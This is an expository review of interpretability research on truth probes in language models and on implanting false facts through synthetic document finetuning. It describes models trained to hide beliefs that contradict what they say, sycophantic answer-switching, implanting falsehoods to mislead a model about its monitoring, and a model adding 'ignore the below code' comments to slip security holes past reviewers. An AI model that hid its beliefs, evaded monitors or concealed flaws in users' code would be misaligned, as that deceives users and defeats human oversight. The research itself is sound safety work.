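Labels help if the labeled sentences are varied enough to separate truth from properties that correlate with it. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, wrote sets of simple, uncontroversial sentences for this purpose and ran them through three sizes of Llama 2. To build their preferred probe, they subtracted the average activation for the false sentences from the average for the true ones. This gives a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far a new sentence's activation lies along it.

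In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and similar sentences with "smaller") classified Spanish translations with more than 95% accuracy. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the published probes with a classifier that had access only to the wording. On the translations, the probes scored 0.97 and the classifier scored 0.49, about the same as guessing. Number comparisons and Spanish vocabulary seem to have nothing in common except that some of the sentences are true. Training on both "larger" and "smaller" mattered, though, since a probe trained on "larger" alone scored 0.07 on "smaller" in the 13-billion-weight model and 0.55 in the 70-billion-weight model.

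Marks and Tegmark also asked the model to label a translation TRUE or FALSE, and shifted its activations along the truth direction as it processed the sentence. They scored the effect from 0, for no change, to 1, if the model labeled false sentences TRUE as confidently as it normally labels true ones. In the 13-billion-weight model, a direction learned from sentences about cities and their negations scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for the reverse. A standard probe trained on the same sentences classified the translations about as well, but shifting activations along its direction scored only 0.33 and 0.52, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the model uses the direction it found.

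A control direction that only separated probable from improbable text scored 0.70 and 0.54, although it was bad at classifying truth in general. Truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish sentences, so some of the main effect may have come from changing how plausible the sentence seemed.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained why probes trained without negations fail on them. They found that two directions were involved, and they approximated a sentence's activations as

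activations ≈ topic average + τ·G + τ·p·P

Here τ is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. G is a general truth direction, and P is a direction that reverses when the sentence contains a negation. The product τ·p is +1 for both "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France", and −1 for both penguin sentences. P alone therefore behaves exactly like the probe in the table.

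In affirmative sentences, true differs from false along G + P, and this is the direction that a probe trained only on them will find. In negated sentences, the difference runs along G − P. How well the probe carries over depends on the product of the two directions:

(G + P)·(G − P) = |G|² − |P|²

If G is stronger, the probe still works on negated sentences. If G and P are equally strong, its accuracy on them is no better than chance, and if P is stronger, it labels true ones false and false ones true. Training on both affirmative and negated sentences makes it possible to isolate G. Bürger and colleagues did this and classified simple statements with 94% accuracy. They also detected, with 95% accuracy, false answers that models gave in more realistic scenarios.

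Bürger and colleagues had looked only at layer 12. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed every layer of four small models. In the 32-layer Llama they studied most closely, a probe trained on affirmative sentences got negated ones almost entirely backwards from layer 4 to layer 10, where P was much stronger than G. The two were about equal at layer 12, and by the middle layers G dominated and the probe worked on negated sentences. The two-dimensional picture therefore seems to describe one stage of the computation rather than the whole model.

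This doesn't fully explain the original failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann had probed the last layers of their model, where G ought to be stronger. The model may have been the problem. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative sentences about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics with the smallest Llama 2 and succeeded on all six with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 assistant, but the researchers counted anything better than guessing as a success.

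Pre-training might well produce a truth direction. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer model on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones. The model first memorized individual facts and much later learned to separate true from false, which improved its predictions of the text that followed. This supports the view that prediction training can make a model sensitive to truth. It also means that the direction may at first indicate what kind of text the model is reading.

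### How far the probes generalize

Truth probes now handle "not" reasonably well in capable models, but other changes still make them fail. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on sentences about how many of two listed cities are in a given country. On lists of five cities, it scored 0.57 (chance is 0.5), while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. The activations therefore carried information about whether the longer sentences were true, but the first probe used the wrong direction to read it. Poulis and colleagues did not check how well the models could count, so errors on the hardest sentences may have come from the models rather than the probes. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) similarly found that probes transferred among sets of factual questions but often failed between different kinds of task.

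Probes are also sensitive to the text around a claim. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" in front of simple factual sentences, the truth direction became almost perpendicular to the original one. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) tested how probes respond to a premise placed before a claim. The probes usually responded to relevant premises, as a measure of belief should, but they often responded to irrelevant context too. These results, along with Haller and colleagues' finding that typos and unusual word order affect probes, suggest that a probe's output for a single phrasing deserves little trust.

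Role-play is harder for truth probes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin, Bürger and colleagues had three models answer questions as characters who reject established facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. They tested eight existing probes on the resulting 8,916 answers. Many failed, particularly at separating correct from incorrect answers given by the same character.

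### From information to belief

A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can work out from a model's activations whether a sentence is true. Levinstein and Herrmann explain with an example why this is not enough for belief. Suppose your uncle's stock tips are always wrong. You can forecast the market perfectly by reversing them. Your forecasts depend entirely on information from him, but they are not his beliefs, since he buys the stocks he thinks will rise. Similarly, the probe's probabilities are the best it can extract, and the model might use the underlying information differently or not at all.

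Interventions such as Marks and Tegmark's give some evidence that a model uses the information a probe finds, because shifting the activations changes the model's verdict. But in their experiment the verdict was a one-word label on the sentence itself, so they tested only a narrow kind of use.

Checking a probe against a model's beliefs also requires an independent way to know what the model believes. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to provide one by training 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said. He confirmed the beliefs by reading the models' chains of thought and testing whether the beliefs carried over to new tasks. Activation-based detectors had done better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie, but their performance dropped sharply on these 13. Only a detector that used another model to read the chain of thought still performed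 well, with an accuracy of 0.82. Cooney attributes this result partly to his procedure, which favored beliefs that were visible in the chain of thought, and he concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. Researchers who use probes to check whether a model has absorbed an implanted false fact face the same problem.

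## Four standards for an internal belief, and a 2026 test of them

Herrmann and Levinstein showed how easily the early truth probes failed, then proposed four requirements for telling whether a probe has found a model's beliefs: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They were looking for a mechanism inside the model that tags a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and whose tag helps determine the model's output.

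They had practical reasons for looking inside the model. Decision theorists usually work out a person's beliefs from her choices, and economists pay forecasters by rules under which honest forecasts earn the most on average. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability *x* of rain and receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if it rains and 1 − *x*² dollars if it stays dry. If she is 70% sure of rain, announcing 0.7 earns her 79 cents on average, more than any other announcement. Announcing 1, for example, earns her 70 cents. Like bets, such payments would not work on a model, but researchers can read every activation, change any of them, and restart the model from exactly the same state as often as they like.

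A model's own explanations may also be misleading. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job applicants and recommends whom to hire. It might reject an applicant because of her race but give a respectable reason. The employer could not discover the real reason just by asking the model.

Herrmann and Levinstein want a representation that functions as a belief inside the model and that people can also find and interpret. Some of their requirements therefore concern measurement more than belief.

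### Accuracy

A candidate is accurate if the probe's readings from the model are mostly true for questions the model should know the answer to. If the readings are degrees of belief, a rule like the forecaster's can score them, so that 0.9 for a true claim scores better than 0.6. Herrmann and Levinstein also suggest including claims that no model could know, such as "There are an even number of stars in the Milky Way", where a reading far from 0.5 would be a bad sign.

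The standard requires accuracy because beliefs should help explain why models perform so well. A model may plan a good dinner for a high-altitude camp because it correctly represents the boiling point of water there. If that representation were usually wrong and the errors didn't affect the plans, something else would explain why the plans were good, and there would be little reason to call the representation a belief.

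One could instead require beliefs to be reasonable given the evidence. If a developer trained a model only on cookbooks that said water boils at a higher temperature on mountains, the model could reasonably represent that as true. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the developer to Descartes's demon, who deceives his victim about everything. They accept that this standard is tenable and may even be more appealing philosophically, but think it is much harder to test. Nobody knows which falsehoods a model ought to believe after training on most of the high-quality internet. They also argue that true beliefs explain success better than merely reasonable ones.

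Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy requirement resembles what philosophers call the principle of charity. Donald Davidson held that we can make sense of someone's beliefs only by assuming that most of them are true. A linguist who meets speakers of an unknown language has to assume that they are usually right about everyday matters, such as whether it is raining or whether there is a chair in the room, though not about subjects like monetary policy. Otherwise she could not connect their words to anything. David Lewis defended a different version, in which we should also attribute to people the errors we would have made with their evidence and training. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this is closer to a standard of reasonableness, so Lewis's version supports the need for charity but not their choice of accuracy as the standard.

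Accuracy alone is not enough because a tester can check it only on settled questions, where truth coincides with properties such as scientific acceptance. The test set also has to leave out unsettled claims that people want a model's view on, such as "humans have free will" and "string theory is the correct framework for understanding quantum gravity".

### Coherence

Herrmann and Levinstein require a model's degrees of belief to roughly obey the probability axioms and to stay the same when a claim is reworded. For example, a probe should give the same reading for "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup." They also require the same probe to work on logical combinations of sentences, which they call richness.

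Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to "Paris is in France" and 0.8 to "Proust was a French author". The chance that at least one claim is false is at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, so the sentence joining them with "and" should get at least 0.7. It should get no more than 0.8, because a combination cannot be more probable than either of its parts. A probe that gave it 0.5 would be incoherent, and one that worked only on the separate sentences would not be rich.

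One reason to require coherence is that nearly all theories of rational belief require it. Another is that a measurement that changes with the wording reveals little about what the model takes the world to be like. Davidson went further and held that an attitude that fits with nothing else is not a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein require only enough coherence to make talk of belief useful, since people are not perfectly coherent either.

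Coherence alone is not enough because many properties besides truth are coherent, as Farquhar and colleagues proved for pairs of claims and their negations. Richness rules out some of these properties, but no test of logic could rule out a probe that tracked what is true in another possible world, such as one where Napoleon won at Waterloo. In that world, too, exactly one of a claim and its negation is true, and an "and" sentence is true only if both parts are. An accuracy test would rule out this probe if the test set included a question whose answer differs between that world and ours.

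### Uniformity

A representation is uniform if one decoding method works on every subject. A probe that distinguishes true from false statements about the locations of cities should also do so for statements about the sizes of numbers. If the truth direction for plants were the exact reverse of the one for cities, Herrmann and Levinstein would count this as two methods. Poulis and colleagues test for uniformity by applying a probe trained on one task to another, and by measuring the cosine similarity between the truth directions for different tasks. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

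Uniformity matters because it would let researchers train a probe on settled facts and then use it where nobody knows the answer. But uniformity is not enough, because a direction for "sounds like an encyclopedia" could also be the same across statements about cities, plants and numbers.

Herrmann and Levinstein say that this requirement is pragmatic. If a model tracked truth differently for every kind of sentence, they would agree that it had beliefs in some sense, but researchers would not know where to look for them. What counts as uniform also depends on the available tools. Marks and Tegmark's probes worked better at later layers for sentences with more complicated logical structure, perhaps because a model has to evaluate *A* and *B* before it can evaluate "*A* and *B*". A method that could predict the right layer for each sentence might be highly uniform, even though a probe fixed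 at one layer would not be.

However, the method can't be arbitrarily complicated, because a large enough probe could compute whether each sentence is true instead of reading it from the model. Critics raised the same worry about the Othello probe, which they said could have learned the rules of the game itself.

### Use

Last, the model must tend to use the representation as a belief when it produces its output. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a customer who wants to save money asks which of two similar record players to buy, one for $50 and one for $75. The model recommends the $50 one because it is cheaper. The experimenter then shifts the activations for "75 is bigger than 50" toward falsity. If the model now recommends the $75 player *because it is cheaper*, the representation has behaved like a belief. The model is still reasoning sensibly toward the customer's goal, but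 it starts from a false claim.

Most real experiments have used a simpler task, in which the model labels a sentence True or False. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), steering along truth directions at the most effective layer and strength switched almost all the labels for every model except Qwen. This is fairly strong evidence that the direction can affect a verdict about truth, but the record player test would show more, because its question is about what to buy.

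Use is hard to test because a belief does not determine behavior on its own. If an experimenter changes the representation of the word "People" from plural to singular, the model should become more likely to continue with "is" than with "are". Changing a belief allows no such simple prediction, since an honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs but would say different things. Use is also not enough to establish belief, because many states that influence a model's output are not beliefs. For example, Marks and Tegmark's control direction for probable text also changed the model's verdicts.

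### Representing grammar and representing truth

Herrmann and Levinstein compare their requirements with three that Jacqueline Harding developed for simpler properties. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding imagines that Google's early language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that the model treated "waltzes" as a verb. For this explanation to be correct, the activations must carry information about parts of speech, and the model must use that information to classify the sentence. Harding also requires that the activations be able, in principle, to *mis*represent the part of speech, because researchers want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes.

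Harding's information criterion corresponds to accuracy, and both lists include use. Herrmann and Levinstein consider a separate misrepresentation requirement redundant, because anything that represents truth could label a true claim false, and testing for use already involves switching the labels. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also rejects this requirement, and objects that Harding's account is less general because it ties representation to a particular task. Generality is especially important for belief, because the hiker draws on the same belief about boiling water when she cooks, answers a quiz question or advises a friend. Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity standard covers different *subjects*, but they acknowledge that nobody has a comprehensive test of use across different *tasks*.

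All four requirements concern a model at one moment. We also expect most of a person's beliefs to stay the same from day to day and to change in an orderly way when she learns something, for example by conditioning on the new evidence as Bayesians recommend. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs must do this. Philosophers agree much less about requirements over time than about consistency at a single time, and in 2024 researchers had no sophisticated way to compare probe readings before and after a change. It is also unclear how stable beliefs should be during training, when the weights are changing. Herrmann and Levinstein think it may be reasonable to demand some stability within a conversation, but they do not develop the idea. Their list therefore omits robustness and responsiveness to evidence, two of the six standards that come from the everyday picture of belief.

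### Beliefs in layers and heads

*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, July 2026) reported a test of all four requirements. It looked for beliefs at two levels of detail, the residual stream and individual attention heads. The attention mechanism in each layer consists of many units called heads. Each head selects earlier tokens, draws information from them and adds its result to the residual stream, a running list of numbers for the current token. A probe on the residual stream reads the combined result of everything the model has computed for that token so far, while a probe on one head reads only that head's contribution.

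The large models did well on accuracy, because their activations were strongly sensitive to truth, and on use, because steering along the probes' directions reliably changed their behavior. The result for uniformity was more conditional, in that the truth directions were consistent across subjects when Mendozza and Søgaard trained the probes on diverse data. This helps anyone who wants to monitor a model, but it is weaker than finding that a probe trained on one subject works on all the others.

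Coherence was only moderate, but it is hard to know how much of the incoherence comes from the models rather than the measurement. Mendozza and Søgaard relied partly on probes calibrated so that, for example, about 80% of the sentences given a probability of 0.8 are true. Calibration fits these probabilities to the facts, so they may not match the model's own confidence, which could be much higher or lower than the facts warrant. The probabilities may also depend on the format of the text. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that a probe trained on plain sentences still separated true from false when the sentences appeared in a chat format, but all its readings shifted. Such a shift does little harm to accuracy, which can depend only on which sentences score higher, but it could easily stop the probabilities of a claim and its negation from adding up to 1.

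The results were particularly encouraging for single attention heads. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in models that abandon a correct answer because the user doubts it. Probes could detect this behavior in several parts of the model, but steering worked best in a few middle-layer heads that attended unusually strongly to the user's expressions of doubt. A single head plausibly gives a cleaner signal because the residual stream mixes that signal with everything else.

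However, an attention head that appears to represent truth in a set of test sentences may do other things elsewhere. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) studied heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 on a broad range of text and concluded that a head's behavior rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. It cites a head that earlier researchers had identified as continuing ordered sequences. On more general text, the same head also copied words, made comparisons and produced acronyms.

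In November, Ghosh (2026), *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, challenged the finding on use more directly. Ghosh told Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models then said that 41–89% of the falsehoods people believed at the time were true, compared with 3–6% without the persona, and the truth probes' readings shifted in the same direction. Removing the truth directions from the activations reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0–13%, even though the shifts resembled a temporary change of belief. Even a probe placed where the model produces its answer accounted for just 1–18% of the effect, although its readings correlated with the answers at 0.82–0.94.

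Steering tests whether pushing the activations along a direction can change the model's answer, while removal tests whether the model relies on that direction in a given case. If the answer stays the same without the direction, the model was not relying on it in that case. Mendozza and Søgaard's steering result is therefore compatible with Ghosh's, but it does not establish that the models normally use the truth directions to produce their answers. Ghosh is less certain about the mechanism than about the effect, and the experiment covered only linear probes. Another direction may carry the persona's views. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reports a direction that separates what people of a given era believed from what even they considered false, and it is almost perpendicular to the truth direction.

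Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have attitudes such as belief under some standard philosophical accounts, including minimal functionalism, a version of the view that a belief is any state that plays the role of a belief. This claim is more qualified than their title suggests. Someone who thinks that role includes responding to evidence over time would also want tests of that.

### Scattered beliefs and false beliefs

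A system could have beliefs without representing truth uniformly. If neuroscientists discovered that the hiker's brain stores facts about cooking in one way and facts about geography in another, nobody would conclude that she lacked beliefs about one of them. Interpretationists would not care how she stored either. A high uniformity score is still good evidence for a single, general mechanism, but a low score is mainly evidence that the probe is flawed or that no such mechanism exists.

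The accuracy standard allows for false beliefs, because Herrmann and Levinstein apply it only to questions where a model should know the answer. They describe true beliefs as a starting point for detecting areas where a model is consistently mistaken. For example, a probe that was accurate on geography and arithmetic might reveal that the model has a false belief about cooking in the mountains. This works only if the probe detects the same property in the new area, so uniformity, the requirement they hold most loosely, is essential for finding false beliefs. Uniformity is also where the method is most likely to fail. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* warns that a probe trained on plain facts may detect some other property in plausible falsehoods.

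A model trained entirely on text about an invented world is a harder case, because it might have beliefs that are mostly false, as the demon's victim does. Its representations would still explain its success at predicting that text, so the argument from success supports the accuracy standard only when the training text mostly agrees with the facts. Herrmann and Levinstein concede in a footnote that reasonableness may be the better standard for models trained on specially selected or machine-written text.

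### Belief or working assumption

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods like these are too fragile to identify beliefs unless researchers also study how models behave in many situations. They worry, among other things, that a probe finds only what its designers thought to look for. In the Othello model, for instance, researchers got very different results when they described the squares in terms of whose turn it was instead of black and white. Results could likewise depend on whether researchers probe for truth or for a property that correlates with it.

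Their main objection is that a probe cannot distinguish belief from what Michael Bratman calls acceptance. To accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. Bratman's term is narrower than Velleman's, which covered believing, supposing and pretending alike. Suppose the hiker has phoned the warden and believes the hut is open. A night outside would be dangerous, so she packs a tent and plans as though the hut were closed. If a friend asked her whether it was open, she would say yes. Her working assumption guides her packing and fits with the rest of her plan, and she could make similar assumptions about any subject. Friedman and Duede conclude that many states would meet the requirements for both belief and acceptance.

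One can tell the two apart by changing the stakes and the evidence separately. If a night outside became harmless, the hiker might drop the assumption and leave the tent at home, but she would have no reason to change her belief about the hut. If the warden phoned back to say the hut had closed, her belief should change. Such tests require the comparisons over time and across situations that Herrmann and Levinstein left open.

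Friedman and Duede propose treating language models as conversational agents and varying their training or instructions, the prompts, the available tools and the earlier conversation. A good test is one that a model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis were false. They illustrate the general approach with an experiment by Geng and colleagues, who asked models whether governments should ban single-use plastics and then observed whether they chose disposable or reusable utensils. After the models debated or read about such issues, their stated views shifted and their choices shifted accordingly.

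The objection holds against existing truth probes, because researchers train them mostly on lists of sentences with nothing at stake, but it does not rule out probes in principle. An experimenter could give a model the same thermometer readings in two prompts, one where a mistake means undercooked potatoes and one where it means an expedition runs out of fuel, and record the activations along with the plans. Friedman and Duede themselves want to combine internal methods with behavioral ones. But they also say that their approach can largely avoid the question of whether models have mental states, and they point out that Geng and colleagues' results make sense without reference to genuine belief. Their proposal therefore adds evidence but not a rival standard for what a belief is.

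Behavior has become a better source of evidence since 2024, when Herrmann and Levinstein wrote that language models do not engage in long-term planning and have no robust way to affect the world. Agents can now plan over the long term and have robust ways to affect the world. Still, behavior alone may not reveal what produced it. Ghosh's probes agreed closely with the models' answers, but the answers mostly came from something other than what the probes detected. This supports Friedman and Duede's distrust of probes, although discovering it required an intervention on the activations.

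## The cake baked at 450°F: how firmly models hold an implanted false fact

Experimenters can retrain a model to affirm a claim it used to reject, instead of briefly shifting its activations. Most cake recipes call for an oven at about 350°F (177°C). In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on thousands of documents in which professional bakers use 450°F (232°C), then tested whether the model believed this or only repeated it.

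A false claim makes a better test than a true one. When a retrained model answers 450°F, the experimenters know where the claim came from, and they still have the original model for comparison. An ordinary model's answer of 350°F could come from any of the many recipes it was trained on, and nobody can check what it would have answered without them. The retrained model also learned 350°F first, so if the retraining made only a superficial change, hard questioning may bring the old answer back.

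### Four simpler measures

The study extends *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (2025), in which Wang, Griffin and colleagues implanted falsehoods for practical reasons. Developers might teach a model wrong instructions for making a dangerous drug, so that someone who got around its safeguards would learn nothing useful. They might also mislead an untrustworthy model about how closely people monitor it. Both plans work only if the model relies on the false claim when it matters.

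Wang and colleagues counted a model as believing a claim if it behaved consistently with the claim in a wide range of contexts, though they were unsure whether models have beliefs in any meaningful sense. They used four measures:

- A factual question with four possible answers, one of which fits the false account. The correct answer may not be among the other three.
- A choice between the true claim and the false one, such as 350°F or 450°F.
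- An open question, such as how hot the oven should be, with a second model judging which account the answer fits.
- A comparison, in which the model reads full descriptions of both accounts and reasons about which is more likely to be true.

Researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on 40,000 documents for each false claim. Haiku agreed with most of the claims, but when it had to choose between the true and false versions, its agreement with the false ones fell steadily as they became less plausible. For example, after training on documents that described gravity as weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square, Haiku used the cube law to solve a physics problem, but it picked the correct law when it read both descriptions.

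Another false claim was that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code". When instructed to hide security holes in a user's code, the trained model sometimes added these comments, even though it almost never endorsed the claim in the comparison. The model also added them without this training when its instructions stated the claim. Acting on a claim is therefore weak evidence of believing it, at least for a model that readily follows whatever its instructions assume.

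Most of these questions are about the claim itself, so a model could do well on them by reproducing the documents. Slocum and colleagues proposed a more demanding standard called belief depth, the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like a fact the model learned in pre-training. It has three parts. The first, generality, is whether the model uses the claim in related tasks and reasoning, which covers both integration and use. The second is robustness, and the third is whether the model's activations for the claim resemble its activations for true statements.

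### Twenty-four falsehoods and three ways to implant them

Slocum and colleagues chose 24 false claims in four grades of plausibility.

| Grade | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Bakers bake cakes at 450°F. Gravity follows an inverse-cube law. |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. |
| Events before the model's training data ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022. |
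| Events after the training data ends | 5 | The US government abandoned its April 2025 tariffs within days. |

Each claim came with a background story of several paragraphs. In the cake story, bakers also use frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract, and add olive oil, vinegar and boiling water to the batter. A story can settle questions that a bare claim leaves open, such as whether a year still lasts 365 days if gravity follows a cube law.

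Results for the most recent events deserve less weight than the others. The experimenters chose surprising real events for this grade, so even the original model often rated the invented versions, in which the event did not happen, as more likely than the true ones. Their published list of false claims also includes the June 2025 attacks on Minnesota lawmakers, which did happen, although this may be a mistake in the list rather than in the experiment.

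The experimenters implanted one claim at a time, usually in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and compared three methods. The simplest method changes only the context, using a system prompt (standing instructions that come before a conversation). Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 of these prompts, each meant to be as convincing as possible, and the experimenters used whichever worked best.

AlphaEdit, a knowledge-editing method, directly alters a small part of a model's weights. It finds a layer that stores a fact and changes what the layer associates with the subject, so that the model completes "The optimal temperature for cake baking is" with 450°F instead of 350°F. It can handle only short, simple sentences, so Slocum and colleagues had to cut each story into separate claims. Very short claims lost the context that connected them, while longer ones obscured the association AlphaEdit was meant to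 change. AlphaEdit may have done poorly partly because it is badly suited to complicated stories.

The last method, synthetic document finetuning, imitates pre-training. A language model lists types of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles, generates ideas for specific documents of each type, then writes and revises them. For each claim, Slocum and colleagues produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens and trained Llama on them together with 40,000 ordinary web texts. They put a short tag at the start of every synthetic document. Without the tag and the web texts, the model tended to bring up the claim in conversations barely related to it.

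### Recipes, ovens and maintenance budgets

A model that believes the cake story should use it without a reminder. In the first test of generality, the experimenters gave the model a practical task, such as writing code for a smart oven or building a web page with a recipe. In the second, they asked about a consequence of the claim without mentioning the claim, such as which safety rules a commercial bakery needs for high temperatures. In the third, they asked for a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from guessed quantities. An estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment, for example, depends on how long ovens last, and hotter ovens wear out sooner.

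Both the prompted and the fine-tuned models usually relied on the implanted claims, even in the indirect questions, while the edited models rarely did. Egregious claims had less influence in the practical tasks. The cake claim is egregious, but in one published example the fine-tuned model still factored 450°F into its estimate of maintenance costs. The cube law even affected a model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

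In one set of transcripts, the implanted claim comes from a "subtle" story in which a researcher named Elena Marconi discovers that traders unconsciously favor prices related by Fibonacci ratios. The experimenters asked the models to estimate the yearly tuition income of graduate programs in the northeastern United States that combine psychology with quantitative finance. The edited model estimated $23.4 million and did not mention the discovery. The prompted model mentioned it and estimated $23 million. The fine-tuned model listed the discovery among the reasons for demand and estimated $66 million. One answer from each model is weak evidence of how the claim affected the totals. The fine-tuned model's answer also repeated several names and figures from the story, so it may reflect recall as much as inference.

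Slocum and colleagues found better evidence of the difference by varying the diversity of the training documents while keeping their number at 40,000. When every document was a paraphrase of the background story, models did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse on the indirect tests. Direct questions therefore can't show whether a model has connected a claim with other facts or can only repeat it. The result does not show how much the models worked out for themselves, though, because 40,000 varied documents about baking may well have covered hot ovens and their upkeep.

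The scores also depend on how the experimenters graded the answers. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer fit the true account or the false one, and the experimenters discarded any answer it marked as ambiguous. For Fermi estimates, they told it to mark an answer as ambiguous if it contained no details specific to either account. Suppose 30 out of 100 estimates of bakery costs use 450°F, 10 use 350°F and 60 name no temperature. The score would be 30 out of 40, or 75%, although only 30% of all the estimates used the false claim.

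For the questions about consequences, the instructions were instead to count an answer that didn't mention the false account as agreeing with the true one. Under that rule, the same 100 answers would score 30%, so percentages from the two tests are not comparable. Comparing methods on a single test is safer, but a method that makes a model mention the claim too readily will still score higher than it should.

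### Doubt, criticism and debate

Next, Slocum and colleagues tried to get the models to abandon the false claims. They first used a system prompt stating that the model had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The prompted models often went back to giving the true answer, but the fine-tuned models' agreement with the false claims fell only slightly. For example, Kansas voters rejected an abortion amendment in 2022, but in the false story it passed by 52% to 48%. After the warning, the prompted model answered that the amendment had failed, while the fine-tuned model repeated the false result.

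In the next test, the model had to find the errors in a text that agreed with the false story. Fine-tuned models usually missed the central falsehood unless it was one of the least plausible. The Kansas model considered whether a court had blocked a six-week abortion ban, then concluded again that the amendment had passed. The prompted model identified the error and added that 59% of voters had rejected the amendment.

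The experimenters also had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against each claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave in, but fine-tuned models held to most claims outside the egregious grade and often argued back with details from the story. In the published Kansas debate, however, the challenger's main objection to the fine-tuned model was weak. It argued that a 52–48 vote was too narrow to change the law so quickly, but a narrow majority can amend a constitution as effectively as a large one. A model that believed the story would be right to ignore this objection, so the debate tests robustness much more than responsiveness to evidence.

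Authoritative evidence had a much larger effect. When the experimenters made it appear that the fine-tuned model had searched the web and found the true account, its agreement with the false claim dropped substantially. But when the original Llama was given a search result supporting the false account, it sided with the falsehood about as often as the fine-tuned model had sided with the truth. Implanted claims therefore respond to evidence much as ordinary knowledge does, although a model that gives up a well-established fact because of one web page may be too easily persuaded.

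Slocum and colleagues also checked whether the models' agreement with the false claims depended on particular wording. They had trained the models only on English documents, but agreement was just as high when they asked the open questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Adding up to ten distracting clauses to a question did not lower agreement either. These results make it unlikely that the training taught the models only to react to certain English phrases.

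### The cube law in use and under review

The fine-tuned Llama repeated the odd behavior that Wang and colleagues had seen in Haiku. The correct law of gravity and the implanted one are

F = Gm₁m₂/r²  and  F = Gm₁m₂/r³

If the distance *r* between two objects doubles, the force falls to a quarter under the first law and to an eighth under the second. Llama used the second law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when the experimenters asked it to critique a text containing that law.

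Haiku had read the correct account just before it chose, so it could have simply recognized the right law. Llama had to supply the correction itself, so the training had not erased the correct law. The critique prompt did include a large hint, that the text came from a model with some false beliefs. To measure the hint's effect, one could give the model a correct physics text with the same warning and count how often it "corrects" something true.

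The training probably added a new disposition without removing the old one, and the question determines which one produces the answer. Neither "Llama believes the cube law" nor "Llama disbelieves the cube law" predicts both answers. On a graded view of belief, the cube law does fairly well on use but badly on robustness and coherence. Asking for a critique also substantially lowered agreement across the egregious claims, so a model that recommends 450°F in a recipe might well reject that temperature when reviewing someone else's.

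### Thinking longer about the cake

If a model held the cake story only superficially, thinking longer might expose the story's conflict with everything else the model had learned about baking. To test this, Slocum and colleagues implanted the cake story and five other claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers. They asked it to think in zero to 30 steps, to analyze the question more and more rigorously, or to imagine that it had between five seconds and a full working day. They also forced it to use an exact number of tokens. In every case, they asked it to look for contradictions with other known facts.

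Longer reasoning made almost no difference. Qwen switched sides partway through its reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. In their summary, Slocum and colleagues describe a cake transcript in which Qwen reasoned for nearly 1,000 tokens, mentioned that 350°F was common advice, and still recommended 450°F.

This is weaker evidence of belief than it may seem. The experimenters stopped at 1,200 tokens because Qwen mostly repeated itself after that. They also suggest that developers have not trained reasoning models to question claims the models hold firmly. If so, Qwen used the extra tokens to elaborate its first answer without checking whether it was right.

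More capable models were no more likely to recognize the claims as false. In several families of open models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, larger models agreed with the implanted claims at least as strongly as smaller ones, and in the GPT-4.1 series the largest model agreed most strongly. Teaching Llama about synthetic document finetuning beforehand, with 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about the method, had no effect either.

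### A probe that passes the claims and a probe that catches them

For the internal tests, Slocum and colleagues first trained an ordinary truth probe on 200 statements about which category something belongs to, such as whether a Colombian airline is a company or a plant. They then turned each two-way question about an implanted claim into two statements. For the cake, one would give the temperature as 350°F and the other as 450°F. A claim passed only if the probe classified the implanted version as true and the original as false.

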